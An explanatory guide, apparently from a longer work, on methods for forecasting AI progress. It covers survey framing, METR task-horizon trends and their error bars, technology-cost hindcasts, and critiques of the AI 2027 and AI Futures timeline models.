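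The criteria must also specify whether each firm counts equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. A question about "AI use among American businesses" could reasonably refer to either figure.

### How wording changes the answers

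Even when a question's source stays the same, people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' forecasts were 2047 for AI outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

If respondents understood it that way, they expected decades to pass between AI becoming able to do every job and AI actually doing every job. But if they thought both questions were about what machines could do, their answers were hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The medians alone don't show how people understood the questions. A question writer can avoid the problem by stating whether AI must be able to do the work or must already be doing it.

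The choice of definition also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. The forecast date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, while the date for outperforming humans was 13 years earlier. Someone could make the change look modest or enormous by citing only one of these dates.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both, but in practice the two forms produce different dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is longer than the whole range of a two-to-ten-year forecast.

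A sensible precaution is to give each form to half of the respondents and publish both results. A forecaster working alone can answer both forms and try to resolve any contradiction. For tracking opinion over time, keeping the wording fixed is more important than improving it, since an improved question starts a new series.

### When a panel has to decide

Some questions will never have an official figure to settle them. Under LEAP's definition of AGI, for example, a system must be able to do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. No statistical agency measures this, so LEAP settles the question by whether a majority of its own panelists agree that AGI exists.

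In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also give about 80%, with a median year of 2047.

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because the medians come from separate answers that may not belong to the same person. It is still a mistake, though an easy one, to drop the condition and report that experts expect AGI by 2050.

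A panel vote can settle almost any question as long as the panel still exists, so the criteria should specify who votes if it closes. The drawback is that respondents are forecasting other people's opinions. Future panelists may have different standards, or may be used to AI systems that would have amazed their predecessors.

Another LEAP question shows how hard such answers can be to interpret. The question, reproduced in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists at the end of 2030 would choose "slow progress", "moderate progress" or "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. Someone who answers 25% for rapid progress may be nearly sure that a quarter of the panel will choose it, or may think there is a one-in-four chance that everybody will. The answer amounts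 to a 25% probability of rapid progress only in the second case. Asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would remove the ambiguity.

According to the same critique, even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* likewise calls the baseline scenario far too aggressive. Respondents who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it as the nearest match, but their answer won't show how much less they expect. An option for "less than any of these" would have been easy to add.

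### Reciprocal scoring

A panel can't vote until after the event, but *reciprocal scoring* gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody will settle in time, or ever. Organizers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to be careful and well informed should predict its median by estimating the truth as well as they can.

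Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, wanted to use the method to estimate the effects of policies. One example is forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so forecasters might predict more deaths with a mandate even if they believe that masks save lives. The researchers instead asked people to assume that the government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe that case, so the forecasts can't be scored against actual outcomes.

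They first tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate.

The two groups with incentives had almost identical median accuracy on their central estimates, and both did better than the control group. When the researchers scored the full range each person gave, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better. That difference matters for multi-year forecasts because the width of the range is often as important as its midpoint.

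The test was also easier than the intended use. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting a more skilled group, so they had a stronger reason to be truthful than if they had been predicting their equals. It adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

Even without collusion, people can be rewarded for giving the same poor answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They can arrive at zero with no effort, 100 million with a quick search, or 500 million with serious modeling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by changing their answer. The researchers propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, so that it is in everyone else's interest to do the work too.

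This solution assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions. Someone with an unusual but correct view would then lose money by reporting it.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong track records have little reason to expect bias from one another. But those records come mostly from short-range questions, and Astral Codex Ten says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If that is right, a participant who noticed the bias would score higher by copying it than by correcting it. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share, though it can show what a skilled group will converge on when its members take a question seriously.

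## Extending a trend, with honest error bars

Once a question has a measure and a date, the simplest forecast is that the measure will keep changing as it has so far. The forecaster plots its past values, fits a line and reads off the value on that date. They then widen that value into an interval to allow for errors in the line and future surprises, and look for anything that might stop the trend early. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but choosing the scale and the starting year is difficult, and either choice can change the answer severalfold.

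### Choosing a scale

A straight line fits a quantity that changes by a similar amount each year. Task horizons, computing power and the price of solar panels change by a similar percentage instead, so forecasters plot their logarithms. Every doubling covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line.

Benchmark scores need different treatment because they can't go above 100%. The usual choice is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds. For a score p, written as a fraction,

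logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says one reason his forecasts from early 2025 were too low is that he had not fully appreciated that a rise in a model's score from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, from 1 in 49 to 1 in 24 when successes are compared with failures. Going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them, from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. In logits, these steps measure 0.71 and 0.81, while the step from 10% to 12% measures only 0.20.

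Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Two years later, a straight line in percentage points gives 12%, a straight line in logits gives 42%, and continued doubling gives 64%. Six months after that, continued doubling gives 128%, which is impossible.

The logit scale also needs adjusting if the real limits are not 0% and 100%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the ceiling, and on a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing raises the floor to 25%. The forecaster can use ln((p − floor) / (ceiling − p)) with their best estimates of the floor and ceiling.

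METR's task horizons rest on the same scale. METR assumes that a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t follows

logit(p) = β × (ln h − ln t),

where h is the model's 50% task horizon and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If h doubles at a steady rate and β stays the same, the model's score on tasks of any fixed length rises in a straight line in logits. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fit puts the 50% task horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% task horizon at roughly 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that value, a doubling of the task horizon would raise success on tasks of a given length from 50% to only about 60%. The same progress can therefore look dramatic as a task horizon and modest as a benchmark score.

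### One series, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR put the 50% task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, at 320 minutes. To find the trend, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their task horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. If the task horizon is H₀ now and doubles every D days, then after t days it will be

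H = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

METR published doubling times for trend lines that start in three different years. Each doubling time gives a different forecast for November 2027, 730 days after the forecast's starting point.

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Task horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | About 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | About 255 hours |
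| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | About 1,600 hours |

In working time, 70 hours is less than two weeks and 1,600 hours is about 40 weeks. A company deciding which projects it might hand to AI would plan very differently for these two cases.

The fit has an error of its own, but it is smaller than this spread. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a forecast of between 600 and 125 hours. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which at a doubling time of 130.8 days leads to between about 135 and 580 hours. Each of these ranges spans a factor of four or five, whereas the choice of starting year spans a factor of 23. METR gives no interval at all for the doubling time since 2024, the one that produces the highest forecast. (Its correction of March 2026 would lower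 the starting value, and every forecast with it, by up to 20%.)

The fitting method also affects the forecast. Connecting GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, directly to Claude Opus 4.5 and ignoring the models in between gives a doubling time of about 150 days instead of 131. This lowers the forecast from 255 hours to about 150 hours.

METR's intervals describe how much the estimates might change with a fresh set of tasks. They don't allow for progress speeding up or slowing down after 2025, so a forecaster who copies the interval from a published trend line will be much too confident. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original work's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements themselves, even before anyone extrapolates from them.

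### Whether the trend has broken

The three forecasts differ so much because progress seems to have sped up around 2024. A forecaster has to decide whether the trend really changed or a run of models happened to do well by chance. Allowing the line to bend never makes the fit worse, so a better fit is weak evidence of a real change, especially if the forecaster chose the date of the bend after looking at the data. The evidence is stronger if the bend predicts later results after its date has been fixed, or if it also appears in measures that use different tasks.

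The speed-up in METR's data looked doubtful at first. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report raised the possibility but had only six data points to support it. By January 2026, most of another year's models had been added, and the speed-up was still there. METR had also changed its tasks, which by itself shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered one GPT-4 version's task horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But the old tasks alone gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 196 over the whole series, so most of the speed-up doesn't depend on the new tasks.

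Epoch AI found a similar speed-up using an index that combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capabilities. The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index and METR's series track largely the same companies' models, so their agreement shows that the speed-up isn't specific to METR's tasks, but not how long the faster pace will last.

A single new model is weak evidence about which line is right. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, and the three doubling times implied a task horizon of roughly 7 to 9 hours for it. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but the true value could easily be half or double that, so the estimate didn't rule out any of the three lines. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but can't be distinguished from noise over shorter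 periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously better, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially.

If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the slowest and fastest lines have to differ by a factor of four before one measurement can clearly favor one of them. Starting from the same point, the lines take about 320 days to diverge that much. By then even the slowest line is above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable, so its test reaches its limit at about the time it could have told the lines apart.

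Until the question is settled, keeping both trends and giving each a probability is better than splitting the difference, because it preserves the forecaster's belief that the outcome depends on which trend continues. Todd split the difference in many of his early forecasts, which turned out too low because progress stayed on the faster trend. Halfway between 70 and 1,600 hours on a logarithmic scale is about 335 hours, which matches neither trend. Someone who used only that figure would say that the task horizon probably won't reach 500 hours by November 2027, while someone who gave each trend an even chance would put the probability of reaching it close to 50%.

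### Where the measure gives out

None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and the 2025 trend depended on only a small part of the set. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which is the range the best models had reached that year. METR responded by adding longer tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the best models have nearly saturated the expanded set too.

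Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, its estimated task horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. METR's curve predicts that a model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds. Models occasionally do, and the fitting procedure accounts for these failures by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated task horizon goes up. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% task horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

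The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest tend to be those whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest scorers in an exam tend to have had some luck. This inflates the task horizons of the best models. METR tried to correct for it by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the task horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% task horizon by roughly 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on these figures. In one simulation, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the task horizon.

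An 80% task horizon is much shorter, so it stays within the range of the tasks for longer. But it depends on the curve's shape in a different way, and other reasonable curves up to double it. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant judged that estimates of 80% task horizons still depend mostly on the modeler's prior assumptions. A forecaster can predict something people can still observe, such as how many of the longest existing tasks a model will complete, instead of a task horizon of 70 hours or more.

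### How wide the interval should be

People who draw a trend line usually assume that departures from it are temporary, so a technology that is ahead of its trend this year will fall back to the line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) instead assumes that an advance is permanent, and that next year's progress starts from wherever this year's ended. It works out the error that a forecaster should expect on that assumption.

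Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock n with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n.

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times that average. The forecast error has two sources.

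Future shocks are one source of forecast error. There will be τ of them, each with variance K², and because they are independent, they add K²τ to the variance of the error. They would add this much even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly.

The other source is the forecaster's estimate of the trend. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast, so the error grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². This contributes K²τ²/m. The past shocks that spoiled the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions simply add:

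variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes and a five-year forecast range, the contributions are equal and the standard deviation is about 3.2K. Twenty past changes reduce the standard deviation to 2.5K, and unlimited data would reduce it only to 2.2K. More history helps a great deal when the forecast range is longer than the record, but much less when it is shorter.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has more probability in its tails. With five past changes, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard deviations to either side instead of the usual two.

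When Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with past data, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. This is probably because the shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, which widens the interval by about 40% at long forecast ranges.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. The record covered 33 past changes, with a K of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030 was about $0.15 per watt, and the full method gives a 95% interval from about $0.02 to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the extra term, the same calculation gives about 1%.

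METR's series is too short to estimate K reliably, but the other technologies give a rough idea of its size. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improved, the less steady its progress was. They fitted two curves to this relationship. Extended to the speed of METR's line since 2019, one curve gives a K of roughly 0.6 and the other roughly 1.0. With six past yearly changes and no extra term, the 95% interval around the 70-hour forecast is about 10 to 480 hours for the smaller K and about 3 to 1,700 hours for the larger. The narrower interval includes the 255-hour forecast, and the wider one includes all three forecasts. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has tested the method on AI capabilities. Farmer and Lafond did not apply their error bars to solar panel production, because production seemed more likely than cost to stray from an exponential path.

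### Tests on past data

Forecasters can test a trend method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

They compared six rules for predicting cost. The best known is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles, perhaps because people learn by making things. A third rule uses only the current year's production. The other three are a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of rules.

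Wright's law did best, with Moore's law only slightly behind. A combination of the two fitted the past well but produced large, erratic forecast errors, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Each technology had so few data points that the combination's extra flexibility mostly captured noise.

Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts because total production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. If production grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate a, then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. This difference matters to a government considering whether to subsidize production, because Wright's law implies that subsidies will lower costs and Moore's law implies that they make no difference. The hindcasts contain few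 cases that could show which law is right.

Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, gave Wright's law the same kind of error formula and again found it only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount. Averaging the two therefore does little to reduce the error, and their agreement should not make a forecaster more confident.

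Nagy and colleagues found that forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the rules. Learning how erratic a particular series has been is therefore more useful than searching for a better curve. Errors also grow as forecasts look further ahead. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of more than five. These are expected errors, not 95% limits, so a real cost outside them would not be surprising.

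Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast range almost exactly as the formula predicted. This is good evidence for the shape of the interval but weaker evidence for its width, because they chose the size of the extra term to match the errors in the same data. They had also removed 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no clear improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so real forecasts would probably have had larger errors.

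The forecasts became more accurate as they used more history, up to 16 years, the most that could be tested properly. That finding favors the line through METR's data that starts in 2019, but progress since then has followed the faster line. Seven years of AI models are too few to show that AI is an exception, but they are a good reason not to rely only on the long record.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every actual value in those four years fell within the forecast intervals. This is encouraging, but the values would also have fallen within intervals that were too wide.

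The tests so far compare formulas with one another, but *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares them with experts. The study took experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies, generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws using data from the same period, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an account from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

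The experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models', so overconfidence is probably part of the explanation. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which no extrapolation from past data could have captured. This also means the six results are not really independent. One of the researchers warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies. In a different decade, the experts could have done better, or the errors could have gone in the other direction. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress at the longest forecast ranges was slightly slower than predicted.

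There is also more than one way to apply Wright's law. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Someone forecasting their cost has to decide whether manufacturers in one region learn from production in another, and whether experience with one design helps with the next. Reasonable answers to these questions can lead to significantly different forecasts, even with the same assumed rate of learning. A forecaster who reports only the uncertainty in that rate leaves out the uncertainty about how to apply the law.

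### What could stop a trend

An interval built from past shocks covers only the kinds of interruption that have already happened, so the forecaster has to look separately for limits that the trend has not yet reached. One way is to divide the quantity into parts and ask which of them are still improving. When Farmer and Lafond wrote, fuel made up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal had shown no long-term trend for 150 years. Even if everything else about a coal plant became free, the electricity could get only two and a half times cheaper.

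Long trends can also fade gradually, and when people notice depends on what they measure. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that the decline in prices has slowed for memory chips, custom chips made by contract manufacturers and Intel's processors, though other evidence contradicts this for Intel. A forecaster who tracked only the number of transistors on a chip might have missed this slowdown.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress on task horizons will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, a developer can increase it quickly by taking money from other kinds of training. A share that starts at 1% can double between six and seven times before it reaches 100%, but one that starts at 25% can double only twice. After that, spending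 on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

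## Building a model from inputs to outcomes

A single trend line works as long as the drivers of progress keep growing at their old rates and progress doesn't change those rates. This may be roughly true of AI for two years, but it is unlikely to hold for ten. A chart of task horizons, for example, doesn't show when the money for training will run short. To allow for that, a forecaster has to project each driver of progress separately. Another reason to do so is that if AI helps researchers build better AI, progress may speed up in a way that past data barely show.

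### A small model

Suppose we want to know when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. The answer depends on how much the company spends on training, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Multiplying these three together gives *effective compute*. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

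The growth rates here are only illustrations. Let spending grow 2.5-fold a year, computing power per dollar 1.6-fold and efficiency 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows by

2.5 × 1.6 × 2.5 = 10 times a year.

The model also needs a capability threshold. If automating all the coding takes 10,000 times today's effective compute, the company reaches that threshold in four years. So far the model only extrapolates a trend, which it divides into three parts.

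Spending is the part most likely to grow more slowly than assumed. At the assumed rate, a company that spends $5 billion now would spend about $195 billion in four years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, so rapid growth may be affordable for a while. It also reports that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. If spending grows only 1.2-fold a year after the first two years, the threshold is 4.9 years away instead of four.

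To add feedback, let AI speed up research on algorithms, by an amount that rises steadily from nothing today to threefold at the threshold. It is easiest to count progress in tenfold steps, so that the threshold is four steps away. After x steps, the number of steps per year is

0.40 + 0.20 + 0.40 × (1 + x/2).

The three terms are the contributions of spending, computing power per dollar and efficiency. When spending slows, its term falls to 0.08, and the company now reaches the threshold in 3.2 years.

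The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| When spending growth slows | After two years | At once: 3.9 years | Never: 2.9 years |
| Yearly growth in computing power per dollar | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold: 3.5 years | 1.9-fold: 3.0 years |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 2-fold: 3.8 years | 3-fold: 2.8 years |
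| Research speed-up at the threshold | 3-fold | None: 4.9 years | 5-fold: 2.5 years |
| Effective compute needed | 10,000 times today's | 1,000,000 times: 5.1 years | 100 times: 1.5 years |

The two inputs that matter most, the threshold and the research speed-up, also have the least data behind them. The ranking depends on how wide a range the forecaster allows for each input, so a published sensitivity analysis should justify the ranges.

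To get a distribution of dates, the forecaster has a computer pick a random value for every input, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the threshold by a given year is the model's probability of reaching it by then. We can do a small version by hand if we treat the three thresholds in the table as equally likely, and do the same for the three speed-ups. The nine combinations take between 1.2 and 7.9 years, with a median of 3.2, and three take two years or less.

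This distribution covers only uncertainty about the inputs. Every run uses the same equation, so if the equation is wrong, more runs won't help.

### From brains to benchmarks

Early models of this kind based their threshold on the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces them to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with the brain in operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing it would take to *train* something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050.

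Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It splits that research into many tasks and estimates how much additional effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date of full automation. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

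Of these dates, only Moravec's 2010 has passed, and it was wrong. It is therefore too early to call the record of this approach surprisingly good, as AI Futures Project does.

### titotal's critique

Most recent models take their threshold from benchmarks instead. The one published with AI 2027 in April 2025 forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended the trend in METR's 80% task horizon until it reached a length the forecasters thought would be enough for such a system. One forecaster set that length at six weeks and another at ten years.

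The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code. The developers had given a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The starting task horizon does not appear in this sum, so on this curve AI becomes able to handle tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, whether its horizon starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. A Reddit user replaced 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, about 36 doublings shorter. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that should delay the result by 13 years. The model's median moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in 2026.

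Anyone with access to a model's code can repeat this test. If an absurd change to the data barely affects the answer, the answer comes from the shape of the curve. The developers had little data to support their choice of shape. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same 11 points, and both matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite task horizon and the other one of a few months.

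The developers preferred a more complicated version of the model, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to the benchmark's scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. One forecaster's most likely date was well outside the range the fitted curve gave. The developers replied that judgment should be able to overrule a fit, which is reasonable, but agreed they should have made this clearer.

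titotal also ran the model backward. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the developers had put the effect of AI tools at between 3% and 30%.

### What the developers changed

The backward run had exposed a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on research. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The developers also made corrections prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

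A 30% chance of an early date would still justify preparing for it, as the developers argue. But if a few months of outside checking can move the median by more than two years, the original distribution was much less reliable than its detailed graphs made it look.

The developers kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the doublings must eventually speed up. This is a fair argument that the curve bends at some point, but it doesn't show that the curve is bending now or that 10% is the right figure. The developers called their choice of curve "fairly arbitrary".

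They also argue that people have to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Readers can at least inspect the model's assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, expresses distrust of the accelerating curve and resets its probability to roughly zero in the code.

### The AI Futures Model

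In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one. Its main inputs are the leading company's research staff and its computing power, including the share available for experiments. Its first milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The model uses METR's task horizons to help estimate how much effective compute that would take.

Automating the coding makes experiments faster to set up, but computing power still limits how many the company can run. The model also tracks *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the research, the pace depends largely on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With every input at its median, improvements in taste alone can't keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20%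 longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The final output is a date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything.

With median inputs, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay |
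|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | About 1 year |

If each discovery makes the next one harder, researchers need more and more effort just to keep up the pace, so a single boost to research speed accelerates progress only temporarily. The small model above makes the mistake of assuming that if AI permanently doubles the speed of research, algorithms will permanently improve twice as fast. Part of the two-year item corrects the same mistake.

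The new model still depends heavily on the shape of the task-horizon curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, replaced the accelerating curve with steady doubling and kept his other inputs the same, the forecast date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time seen since 2024, the date moved back to 2030.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the threshold, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The developers now trust uplift most. They also published a simple version that needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up due to AI, doubles at a steady rate:

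months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. By comparison, the six-week and ten-year thresholds for task horizons are more than six doublings apart, so the choice of threshold matters much less with the new measure.

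It makes the current value more of a problem, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, while a survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder is 2030 if uplift is 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it is 4. METR thinks its figure is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and the employees may well have overestimated their gains. Measuring today's uplift better would improve this forecast more than any refinement of the equation.

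Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) takes the simpler approach of extending existing trends to 2030 and testing each one against bottlenecks that could stop it. This makes it easier to see which assumption was wrong if a forecast fails, and it avoids guessing the threshold for a system that doesn't exist yet. However, extending trends one by one leaves out most of the feedback between them. Over the next few years, this omission may cause less error than a badly estimated feedback loop would, but further ahead the feedback could matter more than everything else in the forecast.

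### Reading someone else's model

A reader should test the code and also check how far the published forecast departs from the model's output. Eli Lifland, another of the developers, got a median of late 2030 for the automated coder from the December model but forecast mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, and the later corrections moved in the same direction. Such adjustments are sensible, but they are based on judgment and not on the simulations.

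Readers also need to know what a forecast assumes about the world. AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation or a voluntary pause would need to add time.

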